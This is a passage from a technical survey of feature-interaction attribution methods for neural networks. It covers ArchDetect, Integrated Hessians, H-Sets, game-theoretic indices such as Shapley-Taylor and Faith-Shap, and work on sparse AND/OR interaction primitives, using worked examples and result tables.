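ArchDetect then merges pairs that overlap, so {1,2} and {2,3} become {1,2,3}. Every pair within a larger interaction also interacts, so merging keeps the larger interaction's members together. Merging can also create groups that don't interact as a whole. For example, $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ has two pairwise interactions and no three-way interaction, but merging still produces {1,2,3}. In a real network, nearly every pair has a score above zero, and merging them all would leave a single group. Tsang and colleagues therefore suggest applying a cutoff before merging, and their figures use the top three pairs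 for text and the top five for images. The reviewer called the choice of cutoff critical and faulted the paper for not explaining how to make it.

### The interaction and the joint effect

Suppose a network gives a text a sentiment score of 0 with no words, −3 with "bad" alone, −3 with "awful" alone and −4 with both. (These numbers are an illustration.) The four-corner difference is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2. Tsang and colleagues object to presenting such a number as the pair's contribution, since a positive score for two negative words contradicts what any reader would expect. Their alternative, ArchAttribute, is the output with only the group's features kept, minus the output at baseline:

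$$\phi(I) = v(I) - v(\emptyset).$$

For "bad" and "awful" this gives −4.

The −4 is the effect of having both words instead of neither, while the +2 is how far that effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. Once "bad" is present, "awful" lowers the score by only 1 instead of 3. In an additive model with interactions, the pairwise term should be +2, because −3 − 3 + 2 = −4. If the pairwise term were −4, the model would add it to the two main effects and predict −10. ArchAttribute avoids this by giving the group one score that replaces the main effects of its members.

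ArchAttribute can't detect interactions by itself. If the two words together scored −6, they would not interact, but ArchAttribute would still give the pair −6, so it relies on ArchDetect to find the groups. If the groups are disjoint and do not interact with one another, their scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. A cutoff that drops weaker interactions will generally break this equality.

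The case for ArchAttribute also depends on what an explanation is for. Tsang and colleagues want explanations to be "coherent", meaning consistent with people's prior beliefs, and they compare their scores with human labels of phrases and image segments. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that a network may reach its prediction for reasons that differ from a person's, so a method that disagrees with the labels isn't necessarily unfaithful. Agreement with human labels is evidence that an explanation is plausible, a weaker property than faithfulness.

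### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use second derivatives instead of output differences. They start from Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues that divides a prediction among single features. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slope with respect to each feature along the way:

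$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The result $\phi_i$ is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it again, to find how much feature $j$ contributed to the importance of feature $i$. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For two different features it gives

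$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Integrated Hessians satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all pairs, plus a score $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature with itself, add up to the output minus the baseline output. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of the feature once its interactions have been subtracted. This differs from the main effect in functional ANOVA or in dividends, as the product $f = x_1x_2$ shows. At (3,4) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 6. The second derivative is 1 and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are both 3, which leaves 3 for each feature with itself. Half of the output of 12 therefore counts as main effects, although neither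 feature changes the output while the other is at its baseline. The four-corner difference assigns all 12 to the pair.

Measuring second derivatives along a path matters because a network can be flat at the input. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. Its output levels off around all four inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. Between the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,1), the output rises and then falls, and Integrated Hessians correctly finds a negative interaction. Integrated Gradients alone gives the features the same scores at (0,0) and (1,1).

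They also compared two language models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

ReLU networks need an extra step. They are made of flat pieces joined at sharp bends, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the bends, where they do not exist. Any method that reads the Hessian directly finds no interactions, even in the AND unit. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

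$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Replacing ReLU with softplus requires no retraining. A larger $\beta$ follows the ReLU more closely but concentrates the bend in a narrower region, which is easier to miss when approximating the integral with a few points. For a one-layer network, the number of points needed has a proven upper bound that grows with $\beta^2$. A smoother network therefore takes less computation to explain but is less like the original network. Four-corner differences avoid this problem because they use the original network's outputs.

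Integrated Hessians is slower than competing methods when there are few features but faster when there are many, because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index would take 1,000 hours for 500 features and 1,000 inputs.

The method handles interactions only between pairs of features, but Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend it by applying Integrated Gradients three or more times. They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to 500 points from a function with two planted triples and one separate planted pair, and their scores recovered this structure. The higher-order scores are harder to interpret, though. Applying Integrated Gradients three times gives separate scores for "1, 1, 2" and "1, 2, 2", and Butler and colleagues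 concede that the difference is not intuitive. They suggest adding the two scores.

### H-Sets: from pairs of pixels to regions

A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to read a list of interacting pairs, so *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian to build groups of pixels. The method first divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a separate network that outlines objects. In a region, it takes the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score as a seed and computes its second derivatives with all other pixels. Pixels whose derivative exceeds 0.5 join the set. If the set is too small, the search continues from the newest pixels, up to a limit of 2,000 or 3,000 pixels depending on the data. The process repeats in other regions until there are five sets.

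Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so they smooth the ReLUs with a different function. They use the Hessian only to find sets of pixels. To score a set, they draw random subsets of it, measure how steeply the output changes as each subset moves from baseline to actual values, and sum the results. They describe this as an estimate of Harsanyi dividends, but the sum has no alternating signs, so a set can score highly because of its pixels' separate effects. The search also keeps only positive second derivatives, which excludes pairs that weaken each other.

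The H-Sets paper tested its method on four image classifiers, using 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet (general photographs) and CUB (birds). The test replaces a method's highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls, so a higher score is better.

| Data and network | Best of five other methods | H-Sets | H-Sets with random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
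| ImageNet, VGG | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

H-Sets scores highest in all eight cases, by 0.01 to 0.05. Its seeds come from Integrated Gradients, which uses only first derivatives. With random seeds instead, it falls below the best competitor in all eight cases. For MobileNet on ImageNet, the score varies only between 0.37 and 0.41 as the Hessian threshold changes from 0.1 to 0.8. These results suggest that much of the advantage comes from starting at important pixels rather than from the second derivatives. The test also measures whether the chosen pixels matter, which they could do without interacting.

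Outlining objects might make an explanation look sensible regardless of what the classifier uses. To check for this, Mehrotra and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on images with a small patch that gave away the answer, and H-Sets highlighted the patch. The method takes 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for Integrated Gradients. The researchers say adapting it to vision transformers would be difficult.

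### Interaction estimates with uncertainty

All these scores are single numbers, and noise in the training data can give a network small interactions that mean nothing. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2020) addresses this by putting a margin of error on each score. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Cui and colleagues approximate this distribution with dropout, which switches units off at random. They leave dropout on after training, so each pass uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different interaction score. The mean of the scores plus or minus two standard deviations forms a 95% credible interval, and they count an interaction as significant if its interval excludes zero. The interval reflects how uncertain the weights remain given the data,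 so it is mainly evidence about the data and not about a single trained network, which has fixed weights and only one score per interaction.

A global interaction score averages second derivatives over the data, with absolute values taken either before or after averaging. Taking them first catches every interaction but prevents noise from canceling. Averaging first lets noise cancel, but real interactions that change sign can also cancel. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ has the mixed second derivative $2x_1$, which averages to zero if $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Cui and colleagues compromise by grouping similar data points, averaging within each group, then taking absolute values and combining the groups. With one group for negative $x_1$ and one for positive $x_1$, the example scores 1. They increase the number of groups until the ranking of interactions settles, which took between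 9 and 15 groups on three real data sets.

To measure false alarms, they shuffled the target values of each data set 500 times, which destroys any real interaction. The table gives the share of pairs that still came out as significant.

| Data set | Average first | Average within groups | Absolute values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21% |
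| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

Cui and colleagues consider the grouped rates close to the intended 5%, although the rate for housing is nearly twice that. Averaging first gives the fewest false alarms but misses the interaction between hour and working day in the bike data, where people rent at different times on working days and days off.

The intervals can change how a user reads a ranking, because the interaction with the highest score may be less certain than those below it. In the housing data, total rooms and population had the highest score, 1.53, with an interval from 0.03 to 3.03. Longitude and latitude came second at 0.90, with a narrower interval from 0.24 to 1.56.

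## Sharing a prediction among groups of features

ArchDetect checks each pair of features in only two contexts, while methods from cooperative game theory average over every context. Many of these game-theoretic methods divide the network's whole output among single features and small groups, so their scores resemble the terms of an additive model with interactions.

### Features as players

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a network, the players are the features, and the payoff for a set $S$ of features is the masked output $v(S)$, computed with all features outside $S$ masked.

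An invented game has three features, a, b and c. Its only nonzero dividends are 2 for a, 3 for the pair ab and 6 for the triple abc. The masked output is then 2 with only a present, 5 with a and b, 2 with a and c, 11 with all three, and 0 otherwise. A list of scores that stops at pairs has no entry for the triple, so it must either drop the 6 or reassign it to other entries. The indices in this section differ mainly in which entries receive it.

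### The axioms

Game theorists choose between scoring rules by stating properties, or axioms, that a fair rule should have. Four of them are standard.

- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output scores zero, and so does every group that contains it.
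- Efficiency: all the scores add up to the full output minus the baseline output. This is the property that Integrated Hessians has under the name of completeness.

For single features, only one rule satisfies all four. It is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, credits each with the change in output when it arrives, and averages over all orders. In the example, b adds 0 if it comes first or follows only c, 3 if it follows only a, and 9 if it comes last. Over the six possible orders the average is 3.5. In terms of dividends, the rule splits each one equally among its members:

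$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}.$$

For b this gives 3/2 + 6/3 = 3.5 again.

Once pairs get scores too, the four axioms no longer determine the scores. Linearity lets us treat each dividend separately. When the 6 from abc is divided, symmetry requires each of the three features to get the same amount $s$ and each of the three pairs to get the same amount $p$, and efficiency requires $3s + 3p = 6$. Any value of $p$ satisfies these requirements if $s = 2 - p$. Each index therefore needs a further requirement, and indices differ in which one they add.

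### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index in 1999. They added a recursive axiom, under which the interaction of a and b is a's share when b is always present minus a's share when b is always absent. In the example, a's Shapley value is 8 with b present and 2 with b absent, so the pair scores 6. In general,

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{d(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

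The pair ab keeps its own 3 and receives half of the 6. The pairs ac and bc also receive half each, so the three pairs together receive one and a half times the 6. The single features keep their Shapley values, which already add up to 11. The Shapley interaction index therefore violates efficiency.

The Banzhaf interaction index uses the same recursive axiom but starts from the Banzhaf value, which gives every context the same weight, whatever its size:

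$$B(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{d(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

The Banzhaf value satisfies a rule about merging instead of efficiency. If we treat b and c as one feature, its Banzhaf value is 4.5, the sum of the separate values, 3 and 1.5. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 4.5, but the separate Shapley values are 3.5 and 2, which add up to 5.5. This difference could matter in text, where someone has to decide whether a phrase counts as one feature or several.

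### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restored efficiency and dropped the recursive axiom. Their extra requirement, the interaction distribution axiom, forbids a higher-order interaction from affecting the scores of smaller groups, except those of the maximum order $k$. Those groups absorb everything larger, in equal parts:

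$$ST(S) = \begin{cases} d(S) & |S| < k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} d(T)\Big/\binom{|T|}{k} & |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, each pair receives a third of the 6, so ab scores 3 + 2 = 5. Feature b has no dividend of its own and scores 0.

### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, asked instead that the scores predict the masked outputs. For any set $S$, adding up the scores $E(T)$ of all the groups inside $S$ should come close to $v(S)$. They choose the scores that minimise

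$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E(T)\Big)^2,$$

where the weight $\mu(S)$ sets how much each subset matters. This is a weighted least-squares problem, and its solution is an additive model of order $k$ whose inputs are "kept" or "masked".

Faith-Banzhaf gives all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features equal weight. Faith-Shap requires an exact match when all features are kept and when none are, and gives every other subset the weight

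$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

These weights favour nearly full and nearly empty subsets. With ten features, a subset of size 1 or 9 counts 70 times as much as one of size 5. Tsai and co-authors prove that, among all such least-squares rules, only Faith-Shap satisfies the four standard axioms. Faith-Banzhaf does not satisfy efficiency but satisfies a version of the merging rule.

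Both have closed forms in terms of dividends. For Faith-Shap,

$$E(S) = d(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|}\,\frac{|S|}{k+|S|}\binom{k}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S\\ |T|>k}} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\, d(T),$$

and for Faith-Banzhaf,

$$E(S) = d(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S\\ |T|>k}} \frac{1}{2^{|T|-|S|}}\binom{|T|-|S|-1}{k-|S|}\, d(T).$$

With $k = 2$, Faith-Shap gives each pair half of the 6, or 3. The three pairs total 9, which is 3 too much, so each single feature, including b, gets −1 to compensate. Faith-Banzhaf also gives each pair 3, but it gives each single feature −1.5 and adds a constant of 0.75.

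| Index, maximum order 2 | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley interaction | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 0.75) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9.5 |

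### Why the pair scores differ

The pair scores all come from the four-corner difference of a and b, which is 3 when c is absent and 9 when c is present. If c is present with probability $t$, the expected difference is $3 + 6t$. Tsai and colleagues collect results that express several indices as averages of this expected difference over $t$, where every feature outside the pair is present with probability $t$.

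The dividend uses only $t = 0$, which gives 3. The Banzhaf index uses only $t = 1/2$, which gives 6. The Shapley interaction index averages evenly over $t$ from 0 to 1 and also gives 6. Shapley-Taylor puts more weight on small $t$ and gives 5. Faith-Shap puts the most weight near the middle and gives 6.

Three of the indices give ab the same value only because the largest interaction here has order 3. The next table shows what share of a larger group's dividend each pair in that group receives.

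| Index, maximum order 2 | Three-way | Four-way | 20-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/19 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/70 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/190 |
| Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/262,144 |

For the network that responds only when all 20 features are present, the Banzhaf indices therefore assign each pair a value near zero, while the Shapley interaction index assigns the 190 pairs values that add up to ten times the network's output.

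### How well the scores predict the masked outputs

We can also treat each row of scores as an additive model and check what it predicts for each subset. The last row gives the reconstruction score over the eight subsets, weighted equally.

| Features kept | Masked output | Dividends up to order 2 | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
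| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| ab | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.75 |
| ac | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |
| bc | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| abc | 11 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 10.25 |
| Reconstruction score | | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Dividends are exact when fewer than three features are present, but miss the entire value of 6 when all three are. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features and for the full set, but has an error of 2 on every pair. Faith-Shap has smaller errors, on both single features and pairs. Faith-Banzhaf is off by 0.75 everywhere, even on the actual prediction, but it has the highest reconstruction score because that score measures exactly what Faith-Banzhaf minimises.

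The table omits the Shapley interaction index because its scores are not meant to be added up. Adding them would give a prediction of 23 for the full set. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, correct this with a family they call n-Shapley values. At order 2, these keep the pair scores and subtract half of each pair's score from the score of each feature in the pair. In the example this gives the same scores as Faith-Shap, although the two would differ if there were a four-way interaction.

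### Arguments for each choice

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that methods of this kind differ in how they distribute dividends, and that the axioms mostly restrict this distribution. They conclude that the right method depends on what the user wants to know.

Dividends and Shapley-Taylor are better for showing what b does by itself. Faith-Shap's −1 for b is misleading, because adding b never lowers the output in the example. The −1 makes sense only together with the pair scores, which are too high for small sets and need a correction. Dhamdhere and colleagues raise a similar objection to main effects obtained by subtracting Shapley interaction scores. In a model that adds up three features and a multiple of their product, these main effects turn negative when the multiple is large enough, even though each feature alone adds 1.

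They also object to how the Shapley interaction index treats a majority vote of three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The index gives every pair 0, even though the output can't be 1 without a pair. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. The objection applies equally to Faith-Shap, which gives 0 to each pair and 1/3 to each feature, as if the features' effects simply added up. But the pairs score 0 because two features help each other when the third is absent and are redundant when it is present, and these effects cancel.

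An objection to Shapley-Taylor is that each feature's main effect depends on a single masked output, the one with only that feature present, which may be unusual. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair loses 0.1 to friction. A person working alone earns nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0. The whole payoff of 5.5 then has to be divided among the 55 pairs, which makes every pair look helpful at +0.1. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the game. If each pair instead loses 0.2, the full team earns exactly 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although teams of two to ten people still earn something.

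For a network, a text with one word kept and all others blanked out is such an unusual case, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on its output there. The Banzhaf indices have a related weakness. In a text of 100 words, about 96% of all subsets keep between 40 and 60 words, so the scores mostly describe the text with about half its words missing. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), Jia, Singh and colleagues nevertheless chose Faith-Banzhaf to select the terms of additive models.

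Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than their own requirement that scores approximate the masked outputs. That seems fair if the scores will serve as a compact model. However, "faithful" here, as in SPEX, means only that the scores fit the masked outputs well.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a function has no interactions above order $k$, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $k$ all equal the dividends, so the three indices are the same. Their proof covers masked outputs computed with independent draws, and also with matching draws if the features are independent. If two of these indices differ at order 2, and estimation error isn't the cause, the network must contain higher-order interactions, which the two indices compress differently into terms of order 2 or lower.

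A score also depends on the maximum order. For the same game, Faith-Shap gives b a score of 3.5 when the maximum order is 1, −1 when it is 2 and 0 when it is 3. A score means little unless the study states the index and the maximum order, along with the masking method, which Sarpong and Commey want every study to state.

In text, pair scores can still be easy to interpret. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model they used to classify film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had a strongly positive score of 0.818.

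### Leakage into single-feature terms

All the reallocations described so far happen because a large interaction has no entry of its own. Some methods move part of an interaction into main effects even when the pair has an entry. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) calls this leakage, following earlier theoretical work by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. Leakage affects methods that apply a single-feature score to its own output, such as Integrated Hessians or the Shapley value applied twice.

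Their example is $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero. At the input (1, 3) the output is 10, of which 1 comes from $x_1$ alone and 9 from its interaction with $x_2$.

| Method | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends, Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |

As with the product $x_1x_2$ earlier, Integrated Hessians counts part of the interaction as main effects. The scores still add up to 10, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

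Baniecki and colleagues trace the leakage to varying both features at once. The credit that $x_2$ receives from the interaction depends on the value of $x_2$, so the second application returns part of it to $x_2$. They instead keep one feature at its actual value and treat its credit as the payoff of a new game among the other features. In the three-feature example, b's Shapley value is 0 when a and c are masked and 3.5 when both are present. Dividing the 3.5 by the Shapley value assigns 2.5 to a and 1 to c. The presence of b also adds 2.5 to a's credit, and the two amounts sum to 5, the Shapley-Taylor score of ab. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this always holds.

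With Shapley values, the new method only splits each Shapley-Taylor pair score in half. Its advantage is that it also works with other single-feature scores, including those that use a transformer's internal attention, and can show when one feature affects another's credit more than the reverse. With Integrated Gradients on the example above, $x_2$ adds 3 to the credit of $x_1$, while $x_1$ adds 6 to the credit of $x_2$.

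The leakage argument is convincing for a user who wants main effects to show only what each feature does alone. By that standard, Faith-Shap's −1 for b is also an interaction effect in a single-feature term. This problem doesn't appear with a function of two features, because Faith-Shap at order 2 can represent such a function exactly. But Faith-Shap's leakage improves the overall fit, whereas Integrated Hessians puts interaction effects in single-feature terms even though its pair score could have held the whole interaction.

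### Computing the scores

Computing exact scores for an arbitrary network requires its output for every subset of features with the rest masked, which means 32,768 outputs for a 15-word review. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore first used Integrated Gradients to pick a few influential words, then computed exact scores only among those.

Sampling subsets is the usual alternative. Tsai and colleagues counted how many masked outputs each index needed to come within a fixed error of its exact values. For 15-word reviews, Faith-Shap needed about 890, Shapley-Taylor 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. For a model of bank customers with 17 features, the counts were about 890, 7,370 and 10,420, in the same order. Part of Faith-Shap's advantage may come from the estimation method, because they fitted it by regression with a penalty that favours few nonzero scores and estimated the other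 two by sampling random orders.

If each masked output is an average over data, errors in these averages can also create false interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which contain a single interaction of known order. With too few samples per average, lower-order interactions appeared that were not in the function. These false interactions vanished with enough samples for a three-way checkerboard. A million samples were enough to detect the interaction in a seven-way checkerboard, but not to measure it precisely.

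*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) describes TN-SHAP, a method first released in October 2025. TN-SHAP avoids going through the subsets by replacing the model with a surrogate that has a convenient structure. The surrogate is made of products of transformed features and is stored as a tensor network, a chain or tree of small tables that together represent a table with $2^n$ entries.

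The three-feature game shows why this helps. Written as a sum of products, it is $2a + 3ab + 6abc$, where each letter is 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Setting a and c to a common value $t$ and subtracting the output without b from the output with b leaves $3t + 6t^2$. This polynomial equals 0, 3 and 9 at, for example, $t$ = 0, 1/2 and 1. Three such values are enough to recover the coefficients 3 and 6, which are the dividends that involve b, grouped by size. Shapley weights depend only on size, so b's value is 3/2 + 6/3 = 3.5. With $n$ features, one Shapley value takes $2n$ evaluations of the surrogate and one pair takes $4(n-1)$. Each evaluation is fast as long as the small tables stay small.

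On standard tabular data sets, TN-SHAP ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method, at similar accuracy. Its scores are exact for the surrogate but approximate for the original model. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's masked outputs are all within $\varepsilon$ of the model's, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ and each pair score within $4\varepsilon$. Checking this condition directly would require all $2^n$ masked outputs, which the method was designed to avoid computing, so in practice a user has to estimate the surrogate's error from a sample of subsets.

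## Finding a few interactions among very many possible ones

The game-theoretic indices assign a score to every group of features up to the maximum order, and the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable. A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of exactly five words. Fitting a separate score to each of these groups would normally require the model's outputs on at least 75 million masked versions of the text.

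A search can work with far fewer outputs if nearly all the scores are close to zero, which researchers call sparsity. Identifying one of the 79 million sets of up to five words takes 27 yes-or-no answers, so identifying 100 sets takes about 2,700. A few thousand masked outputs might therefore hold enough information, but only if the network has that few important sets.

### The case for sparsity

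Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that trained networks have only a few large dividends. The dividends of all subsets of $S$ add up to $v(S)$ for any function, so this fact, which the group calls the universal matching property, is not evidence that only a few dividends are large.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, therefore look for conditions that limit the number of large dividends. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over all sets $S$ of $m$ features. They assume the following.

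- Limited order: every set of more than $M$ features has a dividend of 0.
- Rising confidence: $\bar u(m)$ never falls as $m$ grows, so on average the network is more confident when it sees more of the input.
- Gradual loss: $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$, for some constant $p$. With $p = 1$, for example, half of the features must preserve at least half of the average output.

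To see how these conditions help, let $A_k$ be the sum of all dividends of order $k$. A given set of $k$ features lies inside a random set of $m$ features with probability $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so

$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,A_k.$$

This is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $M$. Rising confidence and gradual loss keep it between $\bar u(1)$ and $m^p\,\bar u(1)$, which prevents any $A_k$ from becoming very large. If $\eta_k$ is the sum of the order-$k$ dividends divided by the sum of their absolute values, the number of order-$k$ dividends of size $\tau$ or more is at most

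$$\frac{|A_k|}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}.$$

The bound is weak when positive and negative dividends nearly cancel, because $\eta_k$ is then close to zero and the bound allows a very large number of them. For example, suppose each of 100 features has a main effect of 1, half of the 4,950 pairs have a dividend of 1, and the other half −1. The pairs cancel on average, so $\bar u(m) = m$ and all three conditions hold, but each pair's effect is as large as a main effect. The conditions don't guarantee sparsity unless cancellation is also limited, as Ren and his co-authors acknowledge.

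Their experiments are more direct evidence. They took 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension data set, chose ten words in each as features, which gives 1,024 subsets per sentence, and computed dividends for three language models from 2022 and 2023. They counted a dividend as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one in the sentence.

| Model | Sentences with rising confidence | Large dividends in those sentences | Large dividends in other sentences | Average proven bound |
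|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

In sentences that meet the condition, only 3% to 5% of the sets have large dividends, compared with 4% to 8% in the other sentences. The proven bound is much looser, at 18% to 29% of all sets. Since the models are also fairly sparse where confidence does not always rise, the proof seems to explain only part of the effect.

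The number of large dividends varies widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the average is 29 and the standard deviation is 52, so some sentences must have many more than 29. Small dividends can also add up. If 970 of them were each 4% as large as the largest and had the same sign, they would total 39 times the largest. Ren and colleagues report that most small dividends shrink roughly exponentially down the ranking, which makes such a large total less likely. All three models are small by today's standards, and ten words are too few to show how the number of large dividends grows in a long text.

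The same paper lists cases where sparsity fails, including random noise in the outputs. A dividend of order 10 adds and subtracts 1,024 masked outputs, so independent noise in each output becomes 32 times larger in the dividend. Sparsity also fails for a network that recognises the sky if any of several patches is blue. With ten patches, this rule has 1,023 nonzero dividends, because a dividend describes an AND and the rule is an OR.

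### AND and OR interactions

To the AND interactions that dividends describe, the group's later work therefore adds OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of their features is present. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) split each masked output into two parts,

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - \gamma_T,$$

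where $\gamma_T$ can be any number. The AND scores are the dividends of $v_{\text{and}}$. The OR scores come from a similar alternating sum over $v_{\text{or}}$, with the kept and masked features exchanged:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features.

Every choice of the numbers $\gamma_T$ reproduces all the masked outputs exactly. For example, the rule "$x_4$ or $x_5$" is one OR interaction, but it also equals $x_4 + x_5 - x_4x_5$, which has three AND terms. To choose between such descriptions, the method picks the $\gamma_T$ that minimize the sum of all the scores' absolute values. This penalty pushes many scores to zero, as the sparsity penalty on a network's weights does in NID.

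The procedure itself creates some of the sparsity. With ten features, it describes 1,024 masked outputs with 2,048 scores. For any function, some best solution sets at least half of those scores to exactly zero, by a basic result in linear programming. A study would need to find far more zeros than that, and more than in a comparable random function, before attributing the sparsity to the network. Plain dividends avoid this problem because a network has only one set of them once the baseline is fixed.

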